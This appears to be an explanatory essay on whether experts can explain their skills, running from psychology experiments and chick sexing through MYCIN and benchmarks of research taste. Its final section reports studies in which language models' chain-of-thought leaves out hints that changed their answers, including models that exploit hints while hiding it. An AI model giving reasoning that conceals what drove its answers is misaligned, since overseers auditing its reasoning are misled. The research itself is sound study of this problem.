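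Ericsson and Simon wrote the main reply to Nisbett and Wilson, *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argue that the accuracy of a report depends on when and how researchers ask for it. On their account, people can report what they are attending to, because short-term memory holds it. Someone multiplying 45 by 17 in her head can report "315" after multiplying 45 by 7, and "765" at the end. When she adds 3 and 4, she can report only "7", because she remembers the answer in a single step. If she thinks aloud, she reports these results as they arise, but if someone asks her later how she did it, she may have forgotten them and have to work out a plausible answer.

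Ericsson and Simon find three problems with the questions in the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. First, some questions led people to theorise. For example, researchers told participants that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked, "Why do you suppose you did?" Second, some were about things that could not be in memory, such as how a reader would have reacted to a story if a passage had been missing. Third, the questions often came too late. Nisbett and Wilson say that researchers usually asked immediately, often within seconds, but a few seconds of other mental work can be enough to erase short-term memory.

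Ericsson and Simon also point to a neglected result in Maier's experiment. Everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. The people who didn't mention it said the solution had come to them all at once.

What people report during a task can match their behaviour extremely well. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, by Schwartz, the reasons people gave were consistent with where they put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. However, these tasks require people to try out simple rules consciously, and the results show only that people followed the rules they stated, not that they knew everything that had led them to try those rules.

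Thinking aloud also seems to disturb the task very little. Karpf compared 40 people who solved problems aloud with 20 who worked silently. Those who spoke took about 50% longer but solved about as many. Asking for reasons has a larger effect. Gagné and Smith asked people to justify each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs. They needed fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards. This partly supports Tsai's claim that being able to explain a skill makes people more successful. But it also means that the reasons people gave described a more deliberate process than they would otherwise have used.

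The main limitation of thinking aloud is that experts' reports are incomplete. Ericsson and Simon say that with practice, the steps of a skill stop passing through short-term memory, so people can no longer report them. People can't report the steps of recognition either, so a grandmaster can say which moves she is considering but not why those moves came to mind. Stichter describes later research that also found experts' reports to be far more accurate when they think aloud than when they explain afterwards, but not very detailed.

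The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often report intermediate results, and Ericsson and Simon accept that people often cannot report what caused their thoughts. If a shopper choosing stockings had thought aloud and said, "These look sheerer," she could have reported her thoughts faithfully and still left out the effect of the stockings' position.

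### Telling male chicks from female ones

Chick sexers are the standard example of experts who cannot explain their skill. Egg producers want to remove male chicks as soon as possible, because males eat feed and never lay eggs. Professional sexers can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for about half a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) explains that the case interests philosophers because sexers seem to have knowledge without a justification for it. In one account that Horsey quotes, a sexer says of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

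In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to explain on a sheet of paper how to tell male chicks from females. Biederman had studied a published set of 18 pictures of chicks' genitals on and off for almost twenty years without seeing how the sexes differed. He and Shiffrar then observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each picture. He circled the "bead", a bump about the size of a pinhead. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, and he agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

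To test the rule, they asked 36 students and faculty members with no experience of chick sexing to sort the 18 pictures. Twenty of them then spent about a minute reading instructions, from which they learned where to find the bead and that it tends to look round in males, "like a ball or watermelon", and pointed or flat in females. Everyone then sorted the pictures again in a different order. Those who had read the instructions improved from 60.5% correct to 84%, while the others fell from 59% to 54.1%. Five professional sexers averaged 72% on the same pictures.

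Biederman and Shiffrar think it highly unlikely that their novices, after a minute's reading, could have matched professionals at a hatchery, where they would also have needed to learn how to hold the chick. The test pictures showed mainly rare and difficult types of chick, and professionals normally handle live birds, so they can press on the bead to see its shape more clearly. One picture fooled all five professionals, apparently because the angle made a concave bead look convex. The psychologists had also worked out the rule from the same 18 pictures they used in the test, so novices might do less well with new ones.

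Which pictures people got wrong is more informative than how many. The correlation between novices' and professionals' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 afterwards, higher than the 0.57 between two halves of the professional group. Another rule might have raised the novices' scores just as much, but it would probably have led to different mistakes. The similarity in mistakes is therefore good evidence that the instructions described something the professionals used, at least when they looked at pictures.

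The sexers could also explain more than the legend suggests. They said they were looking for the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". All of them explained that after a run of males, a sexer must resist the temptation to call the next difficult chick female. But none recalled seeing simple diagrams during training. They had learned by sorting live chicks, which experts then checked. If they could not give a concise account of what they were looking for, one reason may be that nobody had taught it to them in words.

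As with catching a fly ball, observers could state a rule that people with the skill had trouble explaining. But the rule about the bead covers only part of the skill. The professionals said they also matched chicks to "types", of which one sexer counted 45 for each sex and another had heard there were over 1,000. They estimated that they had reached 95% accuracy in about two and a half months, but some needed years to learn the rarest types. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that sexers use the bead's shape for most chicks and remembered types for the others. This partly supports the Dreyfus brothers, who said that experts respond to a huge number of familiar cases. But Biederman and Shiffrar also suggest that an album of labelled pictures could help people learn the rare types much faster. If they are right, the rest of the skill may be describable too, though the description would be long.

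Interviews can fail to capture what an expert knows simply because there is too much to record. Stichter repeats a story about the AI researcher Allen Newell, who tried with a student to record everything a stamp collector knew. They gave up after about forty hours of interviews because they could see no end to it. This does not show that the collector had any knowledge he could not put into words.

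Horsey argues that people who seem to recognise something as a whole are using particular cues without knowing it. In reading experiments, people who were asked whether a word named a flower often said yes to "rows", which sounds like "rose". This suggests that they had converted the letters into sounds, although most readers feel that they recognise whole words at a glance. Bird-watchers identify distant birds by a general impression they call "jizz". A crowd once gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it came closer, they saw that it was a common species with its tail missing, so their impression of the species had evidently depended on the tail.

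Horsey adds that learning about a cue does not make anyone use it automatically. Biederman and Shiffrar's novices had been told to study the pictures carefully, whereas a professional decides in half a second. Someone could therefore state the rule correctly and still need a lot of practice.

### Judging experts by how they learned

Hatcheries could tell which chick sexers were good without understanding how they did it. The hatcheries kept careful records, and sexers could cut open an ambiguous chick to find out its sex. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers a cent for each bird sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake.

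Many professionals work without such clear results. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, ask when to trust their intuitions. Daniel Kahneman was known for research on systematic errors in judgement, and Gary Klein for research on how people such as fire commanders make good decisions quickly. They agreed on two conditions:

- The environment is regular enough to be predictable. The cues a person can observe have a stable relationship to what happens next or to the results of her actions.
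- The person has had an adequate opportunity to learn these regularities, through practice and feedback.

Stichter gives examples from Kahneman's later work. Kahneman doubted that anyone could become skilled at predicting share prices, because the stock market is too irregular. People can learn to pilot a large ship in a harbour, but this is harder than learning to drive a car, partly because the pilot waits longer to see the effect of each action. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise in decision-making develops only under certain conditions.

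These conditions offer an alternative to the articulacy requirement, because an outsider can check both without asking the expert for reasons. She can check the first by seeing whether the cues predicted the outcomes in past cases, and the second by finding out how many cases the expert has judged and how often the expert learned whether the judgement was right. Chick sexers easily meet both conditions, since they sort about a million birds a year and experts check their work during training. A share tipster may fail the first condition even if he explains his choices fluently, and the Dreyfus brothers' ballistics expert might fail the second.

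Meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions shows that a person could have developed a skill, but not that she did. A direct test of her accuracy, where possible, is better evidence. But neither the conditions nor a good record shows that the skill will survive a change in the environment. The network that relied on a watermark, for example, roughly met the conditions, since it had learned from pictures with regular patterns and correct labels.

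### What a language model wrote after studying tutors

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, by Mina Cho and colleagues, compares two ways of turning the skill of expert maths tutors into advice. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and produced a three-step guide. Tutors following it infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it, using a list of options for each step. Cho and colleagues instead had the language model GPT-4o write an eight-step guide from 320 tutoring exchanges in which a child had made a mistake. Each exchange came with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert.

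The researchers then recruited people online who had never tutored maths and gave different groups different guides. Each person replied to five children's mistakes. After exclusions, each group had 85 to 99 people. GPT-4o scored their replies and the experts' replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below the experts' with each kind of guidance.

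| Guidance the novices received | Gap with experts, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Guide the model wrote without seeing any exchanges | 0.482 |
| Guide from interviews with experts | 0.429 |
| Guide the model wrote from 320 exchanges | −0.088 |

The guide based on the exchanges reduced the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 points more than the guide based on interviews did. Novices who used the exchange-based guide scored slightly higher than the experts, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that the two groups were equally good.

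With the model's guide, the gap in how caring the replies sounded was 0.818 points smaller than with the interview guide. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The model's guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, which is easy to do, and about 60% of the novices' replies opened with something like "Good try". The experts had put encouragement into words too, but the interview guide mentioned it only as one of many options. The interviewers may have written up what the experts said in a form that was less helpful to beginners.

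A language model did the scoring, and Cho and colleagues checked its scores against those of eight experienced tutors. The rankings correlated well for caring (0.787) but only moderately for usefulness (0.541), so the scoring could have missed a real difference in usefulness. The study also did not measure whether children learned more from the replies.

There is some evidence that the model learned from the experts' behaviour, since the guide it wrote without seeing the exchanges was no better than the interview guide. In a separate study, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, using guides based on different numbers of exchanges. Its replies scored below or close to the experts' when the guides were based on one to three exchanges, and consistently higher when they were based on many more.

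But if the guide only records what experts know, it is puzzling that the model scored higher than the experts. The guide may have helped the model apply the experts' methods more consistently than they did, and the quality of the model's replies did vary less. Or praise may have counted for more in the scoring than it did when the experts decided how to reply. General advice on correcting students, taken from college teaching websites, produced overall scores about as high as the guide from the exchanges, though the guide led to more useful replies, by 0.404 and 0.603 points in two comparisons. The guide therefore probably contained something specific to teaching maths, but this could have been good advice that the experts themselves did not follow.

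Biederman and Shiffrar came closer to finding out what experts know, because they checked whether their instructions led novices to make the same mistakes as professionals. A similar test for tutoring would use the guide to predict how an expert will respond to a new error, including when she will give a hint, ask a question or leave out praise. The published comparisons measure only how good the replies are. They show that a model can turn examples of expert work into better advice than one set of interviews produced, but they don't show that this advice is what the experts knew and could not say.

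## What building expert systems and learned systems has shown

From the 1960s, Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford University built expert systems on the theory that an expert has learned many specialised facts and rules of thumb, and that she can state them when interviewed. If so, a program that applies the same facts and rules should judge about as well as she does. Engineers who train a system on examples assume instead that it can learn a skill from cases without anyone putting that skill into words.

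### Writing down what doctors know

DENDRAL, one of the first expert systems, worked out the structure of a molecule from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces. At first the programmers wrote chemical facts directly into its code. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by members of the Stanford team that built DENDRAL, gives the example of a function that returned 12 for the atomic weight of carbon. Somebody had to rewrite the function whenever a new element or isotope came up. The team learned to store knowledge separately from the code that used it.

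They applied this lesson in the 1970s to MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on serious infections. In a 1974 session reproduced in the chapter, a user entered a rule in near-English: if an organism is a gram-negative, rod-shaped bacterium that lives without oxygen, came from the patient's blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides. When prompted to rate the rule's certainty on a scale of 1 to 10, the user typed 9. The program stored the rule with a certainty factor of 0.9 and printed it back for approval.

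Certainty factors run from −1 to +1, as *Details of the Consultation System* explains. When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their factors:

CF = CF₁ + CF₂(1 − CF₁)

Two pieces of evidence worth 0.8 and 0.5 therefore gave 0.9.

When MYCIN asked a doctor for information during a consultation, she could type WHY to find out what the information was for. According to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the program responded by finding the rule it was trying to apply and the conclusion that rule would support. If it had asked whether an organism could live without oxygen, it might display the rule about bacteroides. The explanation was faithful because MYCIN was using that rule.

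The explanation was also shallow. Randall Davis, who developed the explanation facility, pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer "why" in any other sense. For example, one rule recommended the antibiotic carbenicillin together with a drug of another type but omitted the fact that the two work better together against certain dangerous infections. William Clancey, who used MYCIN's rules to build a teaching program, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the rules left out both their justification and the strategy behind the order in which the program considered them. An expert who knows why a rule holds can break it in an unusual case. MYCIN could only state its rules, so it would have failed Annas's test, which requires an expert to justify her decisions from principles.

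The system's explanations also did not describe how doctors think. Scott, Clancey and colleagues say in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that a system of this kind need not be a psychological model. Clancey later suggested that the team should have labelled the rules as its own representations of what three particular doctors knew.

### MYCIN against specialists

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program MYCIN on ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis, chosen by a physician who did not know its methods. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student all recommended drugs from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the recommendations without knowing that some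 came from a program.

| Who recommended the treatment | Share of 80 ratings that were "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) in which most raters accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 |
| Average of the five Stanford specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 |
| Patients' own doctors | 57.5% | 7 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, and the patients' own doctors matched it on the last measure. The test therefore shows only that MYCIN was about as good as specialists.

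That still poses a problem for Hubert Dreyfus's account of expert systems. According to notes on his lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (1998), he said that asking experts for rules pushes them back to the first or second of his five stages, and so produces a program at that level. But the medical student, who had just spent six weeks training in infectious diseases, scored less than half as well as MYCIN. Dreyfus had better support for his claim that such programs succeeded only in narrow areas where they did not need common sense. In this test, people had already examined the patients and decided what belonged in the summaries.

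Yu and colleagues attribute the result partly to thoroughness. MYCIN never overlooked a rare disease, and it checked every risk factor. In one case, a subtle clue to tuberculosis was that the patient had symptoms such as headache for a week before coming to hospital. The rules also drew on published research and hundreds of patient records, not only on what specialists said. So a program can match specialists at one narrow kind of judgement by following rules that anyone can read.

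### Why elicitation became the bottleneck

The Stanford team found that getting knowledge into a program was the slowest part of building one. Feigenbaum's experts kept finding exceptions to his rules, until he feared "ten thousand special cases". He blamed the experts' limited awareness of what they knew. Arthur Samuel of IBM spent 35 years improving a checkers program with rules from master players. It once beat a state champion, who then beat it in six games by mail. Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that Samuel also thought the masters did not know enough about their own mental processes, but the brothers themselves thought the masters had no rules to find.

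*Knowledge Engineering* describes more ordinary difficulties. The engineer knew far less medicine than the doctor, and the words doctors used with novices were probably too imprecise for a program. The team had hoped a doctor could add a rule without looking at the others, but some doctors found it hard to choose a certainty factor without comparing similar rules. Doctors also sometimes needed to understand how the program would combine the new rule with the rest.

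The work therefore went in a loop. The doctor proposed a change, and the engineer made it and reran old cases to see whether the change had spoiled any earlier advice. If it had, they discussed the problem and started again. Otherwise the doctor tried new cases until something went wrong. In the early years the team also spent much of its time rewriting the program itself so it could handle new kinds of knowledge.

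Most of these difficulties would arise even with knowledge that people can state. A tax code is already in writing, but programmers need a long time to turn it into software that handles every case correctly. Slow elicitation is therefore weak evidence that expertise is non-propositional. Feigenbaum's complaint suggests instead that interviews are the wrong method, because his experts seem to have recognized exceptions when they saw them but could not list them on request.

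If experts struggled to state what they knew, it made sense to show the program cases instead of interviewing them. The Stanford group also tried this with Meta-DENDRAL, which worked out new rules for interpreting mass spectra from examples. Chemists could still read those rules. Neural networks also learn from examples, but they don't produce a list of rules.

### Networks with skills that nobody had written down

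Interviewing eye doctors could not have produced the retina network's skill, because none of them had it. Researchers later described part of the skill and taught that part to ophthalmologists.

In 2022 the radiologist Judy Gichoya and her colleagues reported that networks could predict patients' recorded race from chest X-rays, although radiologists know of no signs of race in such images. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, depending on the images. The obvious explanations did not account for this; body-mass index, for example, predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, little better than guessing. The networks also kept much of their accuracy after the researchers filtered out so much detail that people could no longer recognise the pictures as X-rays.

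In 2024 William Lotter found that the networks' predictions depended on technical settings used in taking and processing the images, partly because of biases in the hospitals' data. To the extent that a network relies on these settings, it has learned a real pattern in a set of hospital records rather than an anatomical skill that a radiologist could learn from it. In that respect it resembles the network that recognised horses by a watermark more than it resembles the retina network. Lotter's result does not rule out that bodily differences also contribute.

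An AUC of 0.95 could come from either kind of cue. Researchers could tell them apart only by changing the images or by measuring candidate features one at a time.

### Choosing which experiment to run

Scientists usually call skill at deciding which experiment to run next "taste", and many regard it as a matter of intuition. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure this skill in language models, notes its practical value in AI research. A model that picks the right experiment learns more from the same amount of computing.

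In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of taste, which is how well someone chooses experiments on a given problem and learns from the results. They wrote eight new AI research tasks and kept them secret, but published a similar one that they did not use. In that task, the researcher selects 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The aim is to train a small language model to predict good-quality text as accurately as possible.

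To separate choosing experiments from programming them, the same AI system carried out every experiment from a written description, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Twenty-four human experts took part, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard. The main measure compares how quickly the expert and the model got equally far:

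compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed to reach score s / GPU hours the model needed to reach score s

Here s is the worse of the two final scores, and whichever of the two finished with it counts as having needed the full 40 hours. If a model reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours, its multiplier is 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its final results were also better than the experts', but by much less. Measured from a deliberately weak solution, it got 1.14 times as far as they did. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had multipliers of 1.72 and 1.60, but both of their intervals include 1.

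Jaffe and Sherburn averaged up to six attempts by a model on each task but kept only the best human attempt, which put the models at a disadvantage. However, every task came with a quick and reliable score, which favored the models. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by half or slightly more. The fall could be due to chance because there were so few tasks, and the experts did not attempt this harder version.

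### Tacit skill or explicit reasoning

Under the rules, the experts and the models had to say which experiments they wanted and why, but only their final solution counted towards the score. A good score could therefore reflect intuition, written reasoning or both.

Written reasoning seems to help. Opus 5.0, an earlier model, had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a version that had to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could wait idly for a running experiment. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one at its highest setting, although the interval around that estimate includes no improvement. It commonly wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, listed conditions for abandoning an experiment and searched the literature more widely, all explicit methods that a supervisor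 could teach a student.

But reasoning at greater length is probably not the whole explanation. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 had a multiplier of 0.07 at its high setting, about an eighth of Opus 5.0's at its lowest. Unless Opus 5.0 reasons more on "low" than o1 did on "high", it must have learned in training which experiments are worth considering, or how to reason about them more effectively. A more direct test would let a model write only which experiment to run, much as Stuart Dreyfus had Julio Kaplan add numbers while playing chess so that he could not analyse his moves.

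Models have also become better at predicting how an experiment will turn out. The researchers asked several models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results. The best model closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. A scientist who could do this without being able to explain how would be a good example of tacit skill. But the models might be explicitly comparing each experiment with earlier results, and the accuracy of their predictions does not show whether they are.

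The human experts had unexpected difficulty writing complete proposals. A monitoring system rejected proposals that were too vague to carry out or that broke the rules. It rejected about 12 of every 100 from the experts, compared with about 2 of every 100 from Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the experts' rejected proposals left out something necessary. With practice, their rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten GPU hours and the last ten, so they could supply the missing details once they learned that the reader needed them.

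### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied gravitational-wave physicists for 45 years, would put much of what the experts left out in the first of three kinds of tacit knowledge. He distinguishes them by what prevents people from stating what they know:

- Relational tacit knowledge could be stated, but people have not stated it. They may be keeping a secret, assume that everybody knows it, or not realise that it matters.
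- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on human bodies and brains. A physicist can write down rules for balancing a bicycle, but a rider cannot apply them fast enough. If bicycles fell over much more slowly, she might be able to.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. Knowing how to ride through traffic is an example, because what counts as polite or reckless differs between cities and changes over time.

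An early type of laser illustrates the first kind. Collins and Thorne (2026) report in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that scientists who worked from circuit diagrams naturally put the capacitor, a heavy component, on the bench, and their lasers failed. Scientists in contact with a group that had a working laser copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the electrode. This kept a connecting wire short, which turned out to be essential. People could follow the habit without understanding why it worked, and scientists only later explained it in writing.

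MYCIN's builders seem to have struggled mostly with relational knowledge. The retina network's skill is closest to the somatic kind, because the differences it detected were too slight for people to notice unaided, but it does not fit Collins's scheme well because no person had the skill. Collins does not think either kind is out of reach for machines. His case against AI depends on collective tacit knowledge.

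### How physicists dismissed a fringe paper

Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that challenged the standard method of detecting the waves. A physics professor had written it, and one of the group called it "professionally done". The group still decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the author had achieved little. The author and the journal also relied heavily on a closed circle of citations, and the paper resembled other crank attacks on relativity.

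Collins and Thorne argue that judgements like these are almost entirely tacit and that physicists learn them mainly in conversations that language models are not part of. The models might pick up similar criteria from physicists' writing, but Collins and Thorne object that filtering ideas by how common they are would also exclude every radical innovation.

The physicists stated most of these reasons, though, and a model with access to publication records could check several of them. They did not say how much each reason counted, and Collins and Thorne rightly say that nobody could easily specify how much self-citation is too much. This suggests that the judgement goes beyond the stated reasons, but not that conversation is the only way to learn it. Collins and Thorne also did not ask language models to judge the fringe paper, so the example does not directly compare models with physicists.

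### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Their direct comparison uses the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant chooses one of three boxes. One box contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and lets her switch to the remaining box. She should switch, because her first choice has a 1/3 chance of being right, which leaves a 2/3 chance for the remaining box.

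In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. The contestant could see the car, but ChatGPT still went through the usual calculation. Later ChatGPT models gave the right answer. Collins and Thorne suspect that these models had learned from online discussion of the glass doors, or that developers had corrected the mistake by hand.

To test this, they invented a new version of the Monty Hall problem in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game. A survivor might prefer a goat, in which case she should keep her first box, which has a 2/3 chance of containing one. All ten people whose answers they analysed considered that she might prefer a goat. None of the 20 language models they asked in April 2025 considered it, and all of them advised her to switch.

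The contrast is striking, but the conditions differed. The people first received an explanation of the original puzzle and its solution, which may have suggested that the new version had a twist. Collins and Thorne also left out four of the 14 replies. Two gave no reasons, one answering "yes" and the other refusing to switch, and the other two disputed the original solution.

They predicted that models would soon handle the apocalypse version, because people would have discussed it in print. The prompt therefore can't be used to test their theory later, since they already expect models to succeed on it. A fair repeat of the experiment would need new prompts that are kept unpublished. One of Collins's own trials is already a problem for the theory. He kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled this perfectly. He and Thorne admit that how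 it did so "remains a puzzle".

### The argument and current models

Collins and Thorne overstate the limits of current models when they conclude that language models fail as soon as they meet new kinds of questions that nobody has discussed in writing. The TasteVal tasks have no published solutions, and Opus 5.5 did better on them than the best human attempts. An AI model also helped find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in 2026, when there was no published solution for it to repeat.

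They could reply that such work belongs to "hypernormal" science, in which researchers agree so completely on procedures that only puzzles remain. They grant that machines can contribute there. TasteVal does have fixed scores, and mathematicians agree on what a counterexample is. The models' solutions also seem to support this reply. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. But none of the human experts' submissions did either. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined published methods and 8% modified one.

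The reply also requires a way to identify hypernormal science before a machine succeeds at it. Otherwise any success could count as proof that the field was hypernormal. One possible criterion is whether experts agree in advance on what would count as a right answer. If they do not, and their own opinion is the only standard, Collins's argument is stronger.

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, a separate project from TasteVal, comes close to this situation. Models predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model tested in the August 2026 study, Fable 5, matched those answers 60% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

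The researchers did not agree strongly about quality at first either. Their initial ratings matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. The figure rose to 68% after they discussed their ratings and Anthropic kept only those they felt confident about. If the discussion produced part of this increase, that fits Collins's view that specialists form their standards by talking to one another. Despite their low score, the models might still be able to learn those standards without joining the conversation, from a large enough collection of past judgements, just as networks learned to read retinas from labelled photographs.

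### What success at a task shows about how it is done

A high score shows that the available information is enough for the task and that the system can use it, but it is much weaker evidence of how the system does so. MYCIN matched specialists by applying written rules, but the specialists' prescriptions don't show whether they did anything similar.

TasteVal is rare in letting researchers compare methods as well as results. The best human attempts averaged 49 proposed experiments, while Opus 5.5 averaged 24. The strongest experts first repeated a measurement to see how much it varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, and Jaffe and Sherburn judge that models are worse than experts at deciding whether a result is significant. The experts usually changed one thing at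 a time, whereas Fable 5.1 combined several training runs in one experiment.

Despite these differences, Fable 5.1 scored about as well as the experts, perhaps because the task scores varied little by chance. Where results vary more, a researcher who does not check for chance will more often mistake a lucky result for a real improvement. The experts and the model could then perform very differently, despite their similar scores on TasteVal.

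## Experiments on the reasons language models give

A language model will give reasons for almost any answer, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer. Researchers have tested this much as Nisbett and Wilson tested it in people, by changing something and seeing whether the explanation mentions it.

### How a model comes to state reasons

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They produce this text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The reasoning can help produce the answer, as notes on paper help someone do a long sum. But the question also remains in the input, so the model can answer from it directly without relying on the reasoning. If the question contains a clue, the clue may determine the answer while the reasoning supports the same answer on other grounds.

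A user can also ask for an explanation after the model has answered. MYCIN answered such questions by finding the rule it was applying, but a language model has no list of rules to search. It produces text that is likely to follow the question, its answer and the request for an explanation. The transformer design lets it draw on some of the internal activity that produced the answer, so a faithful explanation is possible. But ordinary training does little to favour faithful explanations, because raters can judge whether an explanation is convincing but not whether it is true of the network. Models have wrongly described how they do even simple tasks, such as adding two numbers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model's tendency to agree with its user can produce a coherent but misleading explanation.

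Asking for an explanation can also change the judgement. People who had to justify their moves in the Tower of Hanoi did better, but *From Plausible to Actionable* cites evidence that models sometimes answer less accurately when the prompt also asks them to explain.

### Adding a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the standard test of faithfulness to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer that a supposed authority favoured. The cues systematically changed the models' answers but did not appear in the reasoning the models gave.

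In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to Young. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length doesn't indicate honesty. Chen and colleagues also found that when further training made models exploit hints more, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

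Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer. For example, the prompt says that a Stanford professor favours that answer, or includes what looks like the answer key.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint counts as the cause.
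4. A judge, which is another language model, reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

The five kinds of text hint changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint for 69.7% of them. The table gives the rates for six of the models under two methods of judging. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and counted only reasoning that depended on the hint. The other first counted any reasoning that contained telltale words such as "professor", then used three other models to judge the rest.

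| Model | Acknowledged the hint, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged the hint, judged by word search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

The results of the two methods differ most for the professor hint. The word search classified 97.3% of the reasoning as acknowledging this hint, while Sonnet classified only 53.9% that way. The models apparently often mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds. An auditor could tell from such reasoning that the model had read the professor's opinion, but not that the opinion had decided the answer.

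DeepSeek-R1's rate is almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that the judges used different criteria. A single percentage is therefore a poor guide to how faithful a model is in general.

The rate also depended on the kind of hint. The models' reasoning acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but only 35.5% of the time when the prompt said that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation. Some of this difference could be due to chance. Young asked each question once with each hint, so a model may have changed its answer for an unrelated reason, in which case the hint had no influence to acknowledge. Only 650 answers changed with the earlier-conversation hint, so accidental changes could make up a larger share of them.

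An auditor's findings also depend on whether they read the model's reasoning or its final answers. In a rough word count, references to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

### When leaving out a hint is unfaithful

An explanation can leave out a cause and still be right about the causes it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test mistakes such incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. On three small models, the test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then replaced that reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, so the reasoning had helped produce the original answers even though it did not mention the hint.

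The models also reasoned about each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the small model Gemma 3 4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. For hints in hidden labels or in black squares beside the answers, extra attempts made almost no difference.

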